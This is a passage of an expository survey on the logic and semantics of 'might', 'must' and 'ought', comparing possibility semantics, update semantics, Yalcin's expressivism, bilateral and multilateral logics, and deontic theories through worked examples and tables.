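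"Or" also needs a new definition. q ∨ r is true at a possibility x if every possibility compatible with x is itself compatible with one where q is true or r is true. By this definition, p ∨ ¬p is true at x₃ even though neither p nor ¬p is true there, as can also happen with supervaluations. The possibilities compatible with x₃ are x₂, where p is true, x₄, where ¬p is true, and x₃ itself, which is compatible with both.

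Distributivity then fails at x₃. The formula (p ∨ ¬p) ∧ (◇p ∧ ◇¬p) is true there and describes our ignorance about the coin. The distributive law would turn it into (p ∧ ◇¬p) ∨ (¬p ∧ ◇p). Neither half is true at any possibility, so the whole formula isn't either.

The inference about the dog also fails at x₃. The formula p ∨ □¬p is true at all five possibilities, which explains why "Either the dog is inside or it must be outside" sounds trivial. The formula ¬□¬p is true at x₃ as well, but p is not.

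In this semantics, a set of possibilities counts as a proposition only if every possibility where the proposition is not true is compatible with one where it is false. Ten of the 32 sets of possibilities in the coin model meet this condition. Ordered by entailment, these ten propositions form an ortholattice.

### Which laws survive?

| Classical law | With "might" and "must" |
|---|---|
| p and ¬p are never both true | survives |
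| p ∨ ¬p is always true | survives |
| ¬(p ∧ q) is equivalent to ¬p ∨ ¬q | survives |
| p entails p ∨ q | survives |
| p ∧ (q ∨ r) entails (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ r) | fails |
| p ∨ q and ¬q together entail p | fails |
| If p and q are inconsistent, q entails ¬p | fails |

Proof by cases works only in a restricted form. Without the restriction, we could prove that it is raining from the premise that it might be raining. Either it is raining or it isn't. If it is, we are done. If it isn't, this contradicts the premise, and a contradiction entails everything, including that it is raining. The mistake is in the second case, because once we suppose that it isn't raining, we can no longer rely on "It might be raining". Holliday and Mandelkern therefore forbid using earlier assumptions in such a case, except where this is safe.

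In Holliday and Mandelkern's logic, all the classical laws hold when the formulas have the same level of modality. Every counterexample they found to a classical law combines formulas of different levels, such as p, which contains no modal, and ◇¬p, which contains one. From "Either it must be raining or it must be snowing" and "It's not the case that it must be snowing", we can still infer that it must be raining. In particular, the classical laws hold for sentences without modals, so ordinary reasoning about the weather doesn't change.

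The logic is weaker than quantum logic, which also rejects distributivity but keeps the orthomodular law: if p entails q, then q entails p ∨ (¬p ∧ q). Holliday and Mandelkern accept that "It is raining" entails "It might be raining", so under this law, with ◇p for q, ◇p would entail p ∨ (¬p ∧ ◇p). But ¬p ∧ ◇p is a contradiction, so the disjunction is equivalent to p, and we could again infer that it is raining from the fact that it might be.

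### Truth at a possibility

Holliday and Mandelkern call their system a logic of truth preservation because an inference is valid if its conclusion is true at every possibility where all its premises are. They contrast it with logics of acceptance, which concern what someone who accepts the premises must also accept. In a logic of acceptance, it may be reasonable to infer □p from p, since someone who accepts that it is raining will also accept that it must be raining. In their logic, this inference is invalid, as x₂ shows.

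They support this verdict with an argument about probability. If one sentence entails another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. The probability that the unseen coin landed heads is about one half, but the probability that it must have landed heads is close to zero, because we don't know how it landed. So p does not entail □p in the sense of preserving truth. We need not choose between the two kinds of logic, since we can use them to answer different questions.

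It is less clear how truth at a possibility relates to whether someone's claim is true. In Knobe and Yalcin's story, Fat Tony is alive, yet participants still tended to call B's claim "Fat Tony might be dead" true. On Holliday and Mandelkern's theory, no possibility makes both "Fat Tony is alive" and "Fat Tony might be dead" true. Holliday and Mandelkern could reply that participants were judging B's claim by the information available when B spoke, and would never say, "Fat Tony is alive but might be dead." This is plausible, and Holliday and Mandelkern agree that "might" depends on context. They also think Hacking was right that the truth of a "might" claim can depend on facts nobody knows.

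But the reply doesn't identify the possibility at which B's claim was true. It cannot be one where Fat Tony is alive, even though he was alive when B spoke, so it would have to be one that leaves the matter open, like x₃. The coin has also already landed on one side or the other, but neither "heads" nor "tails" is true at x₃. So x₃ is a good description of what people know about the coin, but not of how it landed.

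## Can "might" and "must" have a meaning without truth values?

If a possibility like x₃ describes what people know about the coin and not how it landed, perhaps the meaning of "might" has nothing to do with how things are. One can ask which information states support "It might be raining" instead of asking when it is true. Several theories explain the meaning of "might" this way, and a small example is enough to compare them. The people in a windowless office do not know whether it is raining. Their information leaves open two worlds, r, where it is raining, and d, where it is dry, so their information state is {r, d}. Someone who goes outside moves to {r} or {d}. Let p be "it is raining".

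### "Might" as a test

On a dynamic theory of meaning, you know what a sentence means if you know how it changes the information of anyone who accepts it. Veltman (1996), in *Defaults in Update Semantics*, writes s[A] for the result of updating a state s with a sentence A:

- s[p] contains the worlds in s where p is true.
- s[¬A] contains the worlds in s that are not in s[A].
- s[◇A] is s itself if s[A] contains at least one world, and otherwise it is the empty set.

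Updating {r, d} with p gives {r}. Updating it with ◇p changes nothing, because {r, d}[p] is not empty. "Might" tests the state as a whole. If the state passes, it stays unchanged. If it fails, the result is the empty set, which Veltman calls the absurd state because it rules out every world.

A state supports a sentence if updating with the sentence leaves the state unchanged. This relation is acceptance, and it has little to do with truth. Suppose someone relies on a bad forecast and is in the state {d} while it is raining. Then p is true, but adding it to {d} produces the absurd state. This person should revise {d}, but the clauses do not describe how.

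The order of the sentences matters:

- {r, d}[p] = {r}, and {r}[◇¬p] is the empty set.
- {r, d}[◇¬p] = {r, d}, and {r, d}[p] = {r}.

"It is raining. It might not be raining" therefore leads to absurdity, but the reverse order does not. In Veltman's own example, someone knocks at the door, and we can say "Maybe it's John" and then "It's Mary", but it would then be silly to add "Maybe it's John".

In Veltman's language "might" can only stand at the front of a sentence, so p ∧ ◇¬p is not a formula. Jeroen Groenendijk, Martin Stokhof and Veltman published a richer system in the same year, in which updating with a conjunction means updating with its first half and then its second. In this system p ∧ ◇¬p always leads to the absurd state, but ◇¬p ∧ p turns {r, d} into {r}. Holliday and Mandelkern object that people hear no such difference, and that "It might not be raining and it is" sounds just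 as bad. The knock at the door is not a counterexample, because somebody opens the door between the two remarks. Asking which states support the conjunction works better than asking what updating with it does, since no non-empty state supports it in either order.

Veltman concludes that "might" sentences do not express propositions. It makes no sense to speak of the worlds where it might be raining, because whether it might be raining is "not a property of the world but of your knowledge of the world".

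### Truth at a pair

Yalcin's semantics from 2007 does assign the values true and false, but to a sentence at a pair (w, s) of a world and an information state:

- p is true at (w, s) if p is true at w.
- ◇A is true at (w, s) if A is true at (v, s) for at least one world v in s.
- □A is true at (w, s) if A is true at (v, s) for every world v in s.

"And", "or" and "not" keep their truth tables. A state s supports A if A is true at (w, s) for every w in s. We can now check p ∧ ◇¬p:

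| Pair | p | ◇¬p | p ∧ ◇¬p |
|---|---|---|---|
| (r, {r, d}) | true | true | true |
| (d, {r, d}) | false | true | false |
| (r, {r}) | true | false | false |
| (d, {d}) | false | true | false |

The conjunction is true at the first pair but false at the second, so {r, d} does not support it. The states {r} and {d} do not support it either. If supposing something means temporarily adopting a state that supports it, nobody can suppose that it is raining and might not be. People can suppose "It is raining and I don't know it", because there are worlds where both halves are true.

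"It is raining and it might not be" is true at (r, {r, d}). For a contextualist, the second member of the pair comes from the speakers, and the result is the truth value of what they say. A contextualist therefore has to agree that if it is raining, the people in the office would speak truly if they said this sentence. MacFarlane takes the second member from whoever assesses the claim, while Yalcin does not take it from anyone. For Yalcin, the values at pairs are only steps in working out which states support a sentence, and they could be called 1 and 0 instead. Each formula has exactly one of the two values at every pair, so the calculation is bivalent. But a world alone does not give "It might be raining" a value, and Yalcin denies that the sentence describes any fact about the weather or the speaker's knowledge.

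On this view, someone who says that it might be raining expresses a state of mind that does not rule out rain. To believe that it might be raining is to have beliefs compatible with rain, not to have a belief about one's own beliefs. Philosophers call this kind of theory expressivist, by analogy with the view that "Stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval of stealing rather than describing anything.

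One can also define truth in terms of support, as *Inquisitive Action Logic* (Ciardelli, 2026) does for a logic with formulas for both questions and statements. A formula is true at a world if the state containing only that world supports it. It is truth-conditional if a state supports it exactly when it is true at every world in the state. The question whether it is raining is not truth-conditional. The states {r} and {d} both support it, so it is true at both worlds, but {r, d} does not support it.

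"It might be raining" fails the same test. The state {r} supports it and {d} does not, so it is true at exactly the same worlds as "It is raining". But {r, d} supports "It might be raining" and does not support "It is raining". The formulas p and ◇p therefore differ in meaning only at states with more than one world, and truth at single worlds cannot express that difference.

### Asserting, rejecting and "perhaps"

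Failing to support a sentence is different from rejecting it. The people in the office cannot assert that it is raining, but they cannot deny it either. A bilateral semantics gives every connective one condition for assertion and another for rejection. Aloni (2022), in *Logic and conversation*, developed such a semantics to explain free choice permission:

| Formula | A state s supports it if | A state s rejects it if |
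|---|---|---|
| p | p is true at every world in s | p is false at every world in s |
| ¬A | s rejects A | s supports A |
| A ∧ B | s supports A and supports B | s is the union of a part that rejects A and a part that rejects B |
| A ∨ B | s is the union of a part that supports A and a part that supports B | s rejects A and rejects B |
| ◇A | for each world in s, some non-empty set of worlds accessible from it supports A | for each world in s, the set of all worlds accessible from it rejects A |

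The parts may overlap or be empty. For epistemic modals, Aloni assumes that the worlds accessible from any world in s are exactly the worlds in s. Then {r, d} supports ◇¬p, because {d} supports ¬p, but {r, d} does not support p. The state {r} supports p but rejects ◇¬p. The state {d} rejects p. So again no non-empty state supports p ∧ ◇¬p.

As with supervaluations, {r, d} supports p ∨ ¬p without supporting p or ¬p, because we can divide it into {r} and {d}. A less welcome result is that {r, d} does not reject p ∧ ◇¬p. To reject it, we would have to divide {r, d} into a part that rejects p and a part that rejects ◇¬p. The first part cannot contain r, and the second must be empty because a dry world is accessible from both r and d. The people in the office can therefore neither assert nor reject the sentence, although we would expect them to reject a contradiction whatever they know about the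 weather.

In *State-based Modal Logics for Free Choice*, Aloni, Anttila and Yang (2023) give complete proof rules for this logic and explain why it needs separate conditions for rejection. The logic has a special formula that every state except the empty one supports, which Aloni uses to model people's tendency to ignore empty cases. Two sentences built with this formula can have exactly the same supporting states even though their negations have different ones. The states that support a sentence therefore don't determine what its negation means.

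Luca Incurvati and Julian Schlöder start from speech acts and rules of inference. Their logic is multilateral, meaning it distinguishes several kinds of speech act. A speaker can strongly assert p ("It is raining"), weakly assert it ("Perhaps it is raining"), or weakly reject it, which means declining to accept p but not asserting ¬p. In the office, people can weakly assert both p and ¬p but cannot strongly assert either. The rule for "might" allows one to infer a strong assertion of ◇A from a weak assertion of A, and vice versa.

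Strongly asserting p ∧ ◇¬p is then incoherent:

1. Strongly assert p ∧ ◇¬p.
2. Strongly assert p, from 1.
3. Strongly assert ◇¬p, from 1.
4. Weakly assert ¬p, from 3 by the rule for "might".
5. Weakly reject p, from 4.
6. Lines 2 and 5 are incompatible.

"It might not be raining" (◇¬p) does not entail "It is not raining" (¬p). Given ◇¬p, strongly asserting p leads to absurdity, but the rules then only let us weakly reject p. That gives us "Perhaps it is not raining", which repeats the premise.

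This is a better use of rules than the attempt to define "obligatory" by what follows from obligations, because the rule for "might" introduces the word from an act that does not involve it. English gives some evidence that this is a separate act. "Perhaps" sounds odd after "if" or "it is not the case that", as one would expect of a word that marks what the speaker is doing, while "might" fits there easily.

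### Why contraposition fails

In textbook logic, a valid inference preserves truth. If sentences with "might" don't describe facts, a valid inference has to preserve something else, and the obvious candidate is acceptance. An argument is then valid if every state that supports its premises also supports its conclusion.

Veltman considers two other definitions. On one, an argument is valid if updating any state with the premises in order produces a state that supports the conclusion. On the other, this only has to hold for the state of total ignorance. All three definitions give classical logic for sentences without "might", but they differ for sentences with it. Someone who knows nothing should accept that it might be raining, so on the last definition ◇p follows without any premises. But it does not follow from ¬p, so adding a premise removes a conclusion. The first of the three definitions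 doesn't have this effect.

With □p as ¬◇¬p, Yalcin's and Aloni's clauses agree about the three non-empty states in our example:

| Formula | {r} | {d} | {r, d} |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | supports | does not | does not |
| □p | supports | does not | does not |
| ¬p | does not | supports | does not |
| ¬□p | does not | supports | supports |

The first two rows are the same, so p entails □p. In classical logic, if A entails B, then ¬B entails ¬A, a principle called contraposition. If it held here, "It is not the case that it must be raining" would entail "It is not raining". But {r, d} supports the first sentence and not the second, so contraposition fails.

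The failure occurs because the people in the office do not know whether it is raining, so they do not accept "It is raining", but they do know that the matter is open, so they can deny "It must be raining". Reasoning by cases fails for a similar reason. It would take us from "It is raining or it is not" to "It must be raining or it must not be", which is false at both pairs with {r, d}.

One might object to the inference from p to □p because nobody watching a downpour says, "It must be raining." Dowell (2025), in *Deontic Modal Expressions*, describes Jessica Rett's view that epistemic "must" requires the speaker to have inferred the conclusion. Seeing people come in with wet umbrellas meets this requirement, but watching the rain or hearing about it from a colleague does not. If the requirement concerns only how the speaker came to know, the example is compatible with the inference, since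 someone watching the downpour would not accept that it might be dry.

### Contradictions inside longer sentences

Expressivists face the Frege–Geach problem, since "Stealing is wrong" expresses no disapproval after "if". Yalcin's clauses avoid the simplest version of it, because they determine a value for ◇A inside any longer formula. But the values are not always the right ones. Consider "Either it is raining and might not be, or it isn't raining and might be":

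(p ∧ ◇¬p) ∨ (¬p ∧ ◇p).

The first half is true at (r, {r, d}) and the second half at (d, {r, d}), so {r, d} supports the whole. Yalcin's semantics predicts that the people in the office could sensibly say this, although it sounds terrible. The same goes for ◇(p ∧ ◇¬p). Holliday and Mandelkern also credit Justin Helms with observing that ◇p entails p ∨ (¬p ∧ ◇p) on such theories. This is strange because the second half of the conclusion sounds contradictory, so the conclusion seems to reduce to p.

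Incurvati and Schlöder's logic also treats these sentences as consistent, but they add a conversational rule that one may assert "A or B" only if one can suppose A and can suppose B. Since nobody can suppose an epistemic contradiction, nobody may assert the disjunction. Holliday and Mandelkern reply that saying Sue believes the disjunction also seems to ascribe incoherent beliefs to her. The rule cannot explain this, because we may report that someone believes what nobody could suppose, as when we say that Sue believes both that it is raining and that it isn't.

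Aloni's 2022 semantics has the same difficulty. When we divide {r, d} into {r} and {d} to evaluate the "or", d is still accessible from r. Therefore {r} supports p ∧ ◇¬p and {d} supports ¬p ∧ ◇p, so {r, d} supports the disjunction.

A newer version of the logic, in *Teams, Truthmakers, Translations* (Aloni, Baltag and colleagues, 2026), gives a better result. It has no accessibility relation, and a state supports ◇A if some non-empty part of that state supports A. The part {r} does not support ◇¬p because it has no dry part, and the empty part does not support it because it has no non-empty parts. Nothing supports p ∧ ◇¬p or ¬p ∧ ◇p, so nothing supports their disjunction. But {r, d} does support (p ∨ ¬p) ∧ (◇p ∧ ◇¬p), which expresses ignorance about p, so the distributive law fails, as it should.

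However, evaluating modals at parts of a state causes a problem. Peter Hawke and Shane Steinert-Threlkeld use a similar semantics, in which a part supports □p if p is true throughout that part. Every state then supports "It must be raining or it must not be raining", because we can always divide it into its rainy worlds and its dry ones. Holliday and Mandelkern object that this sentence is a stronger claim than "It is raining or it isn't", and that the people in the office should not accept it. So disjunctions of epistemic contradictions are acceptable if the parts keep the information of the whole state, and a substantial claim about what is settled becomes trivial if they don't. Holliday and Mandelkern's own logic has neither problem.

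The main result in the 2026 paper is a translation of the new logic into a classical modal logic whose points represent states. Each formula has two translations, one for when a state supports it and one for when a state rejects it. "A or B" becomes a formula that is true at a state if we can form that state by joining one that supports A to one that supports B. One formula entails another in the new logic exactly when its translation, together with two fixed assumptions, classically entails the other's. The approach is modeled on Kurt Gödel's 1933 translation of intuitionistic logic into modal logic. "It might be raining" still has no truth value, but "The state {r, d} supports 'It might be raining'" is true in the ordinary sense, and classical logic is enough for reasoning about such truths, much as it is for reasoning about which norms a council has issued.

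The verb "know" raises a different problem for expressivism. If believing that p might be so is having beliefs compatible with p, then knowing it should be having knowledge compatible with p. But every truth is compatible with what anyone knows. Holliday and Mandelkern imagine that a treasure is buried in Alaska but Blackbeard is sure it is at sea. Blackbeard does not know that the treasure might be in Alaska, but this account implies that he does. One could add that he must also believe that it might be there, which he doesn't. This gives the right answer, but "know that might p" then no longer depends only on what his knowledge leaves open. Expressivists have proposed several such complications.

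### Disagreeing without a fact

When Sally says Joe might be in Boston and George says he can't be, they seem to disagree. But if Sally's sentence doesn't describe a fact, it is unclear what they disagree about.

An expressivist can answer that no one person could be in both Sally's and George's states at once, because hers leaves Boston open as a possibility and his rules it out. This answer is incomplete, since their states would differ even if they never talked, and lacking someone's information is not the same as disagreeing with them. They disagree because Sally proposes treating Boston as a possibility in their conversation and George refuses.

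This account explains well why Sally takes her claim back. In Veltman's semantics, learning more makes a state smaller, and the smaller state can fail the test for ◇p that the larger one passed. Sally was therefore entitled to make her claim, even though she can no longer repeat it now that she knows more. The account also fits Knobe and Yalcin's finding that people were more willing to agree that Sally should take back her claim than that it was false.

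Their finding about Fat Tony is harder to explain. An expressivist still has to say what people mean when they call a "might" claim true. The obvious minimalist proposal, that calling a claim true is just a way of accepting it, does not fit this finding. All the participants knew that Fat Tony was alive, so none could accept "Fat Tony might be dead", yet they tended to call the claim true. Perhaps they meant that the expert was entitled to make it. In that case they were using "true" to express something other than acceptance, and the experiments support expressivism no more than relativism.

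### A coin that must have landed heads

Holliday and Mandelkern use the example of an unseen coin to argue against the inference from p to □p. "Heads" has a probability of about one half and "must be heads" a probability of about zero, so the inference does not preserve probability.

Defenders of acceptance can reply that their kind of validity is meant to preserve certainty, not probability. If you are certain that the coin landed heads, you should be certain that it must have, but if you are less than certain, the inference does not settle how likely the conclusion is. Holliday and Mandelkern accept this and sketch how to define a logic of acceptance on top of their own theory. But they argue that we also want to know which inferences preserve probability, and such a logic leaves that question unanswered.

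Yalcin's pairs seem to provide an answer. Let the worlds h and t each have a probability of one half, and keep the state fixed as {h, t}. "The coin landed heads" is true at (h, {h, t}) and false at (t, {h, t}), so its probability is one half. "The coin must have landed heads" is false at both pairs, so its probability is zero. These are the right probabilities, and the calculation uses only values at pairs, without assuming that the "must" sentence describes a fact. But "The coin landed heads and might not have" is also true at (h, {h, t}), so this contradiction gets a probability of one half. The problem about disjunctions has the same source.

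If there are only states and no pairs, we cannot do even this calculation. Every state that supports p also supports □p, so whatever probabilities we assign to the states, □p will be at least as probable as p. It is also unclear what such probabilities would measure, since the probability that a coin landed heads is different from the probability that somebody's information supports "heads".

Another example counts against the view that "must" claims have no probability. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the coin has heads on both sides. If someone says, "The coin must have landed heads," we can answer that there is a 50% chance that this is true. An expressivist can fairly reply that "must" here plausibly refers to how the coin is made, and that a sentence about what the coin's construction guarantees describes a fact. The original coin is harder for the expressivist, because "must" can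 only concern what people know in that case, and people still find it natural to say that the claim's probability is about zero.

### Plans, preferences and "ought"

The main evidence for these theories does not apply to "ought". Aloni points out that "You should have gone to the store, but you didn't" is coherent, unlike "It might be raining, but it isn't". The accessible worlds for deontic modals are therefore not simply those compatible with the speaker's information.

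The best argument for treating the two alike is that what people ought to do can depend on what they know. In Derek Parfit's example, as Dowell presents it, ten miners are trapped together in either shaft A or shaft B, and nobody knows which. Both shafts are about to flood, and we have enough sandbags to block only one. If we block the shaft the miners are in, all ten live. If we block the other shaft, all ten die, and if we block neither, one dies. It seems we ought to block neither. But if we learn that the miners are in shaft A, we ought to block shaft A.

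Yalcin models this with hyperplans. A hyperplan h takes an information state s and selects the worlds in s that it permits, written h(s). "Ought A" is true at a world w, a hyperplan h and a state s if A is true at every world in h(s). In the miners' case, a sensible hyperplan selects worlds where we block neither shaft as long as the miners could be in either one, given the state. Once the state includes only worlds where the miners are in shaft A, the hyperplan selects worlds where we block shaft A, none of which it permitted before. Someone who says "We ought to block neither" expresses a plan rather than describing a fact about what is required.

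Sentences that combine facts and permissions, such as "Either Pat is in town or Alex may skateboard", cause difficulties. In Yalcin's theory, the state of a conversation consists of one information state and one set of hyperplans. William Starr objects that speakers cannot tell from this disjunction whether to change the information state or the set of hyperplans, so it communicates nothing. Dowell shows how to repair this by using many such pairs. After the disjunction, each remaining pair either contains only worlds where Pat is in town or contains only hyperplans that let Alex skateboard, and the speakers leave open which kind is right.

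Malte Willer offers a dynamic theory instead. Roughly, a conversation supports "must A" if A is true at the best of the worlds the conversation leaves open. This lets Willer keep both kinds of detachment in Chisholm's puzzle. We can first infer that Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming, and withdraw this when we learn that he is staying at home. But the theory has trouble with a mother's complaint that her son Sam ought to go to confession and won't, because no open world is left in which he goes. Willer therefore puts such worlds back. Dowell finds this ad hoc, since nothing in the theory determines when to put them back, as for Sam, and when to leave them out, as for Jones.

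In Starr's theory, accepting "must A" means coming to prefer worlds where A is true. This fits advice and commands, but an example from Dowell shows that it doesn't fit every use of "must". Two feminists are discussing an all-male club, and one lists its rules, including that members must not bring women to networking events. The other believes her, but neither comes to prefer or plan that women be kept out. Yalcin's theory has the same problem. Similarly, someone who says "There ought to be less famine" isn't telling anyone what to do.

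Dowell concludes that the standard semantics, in which modals range over possible worlds and context determines how to rank those worlds, still has the strongest support. It can handle the miners case by ranking our options according to our evidence, and the club's rules by ranking worlds according to those rules. An expressivist could reply that the feminist is stating a norm-proposition, which is true or false, and that expressivism covers only people who are deciding what to do or telling others what to do. That restriction fits the distinction between norms and statements about them. But the club's secretary can lay down the rule in the same words the feminist uses to report it, so the expressivist has to say that "must" means something different in each case, or explain how it can have the same meaning in both.
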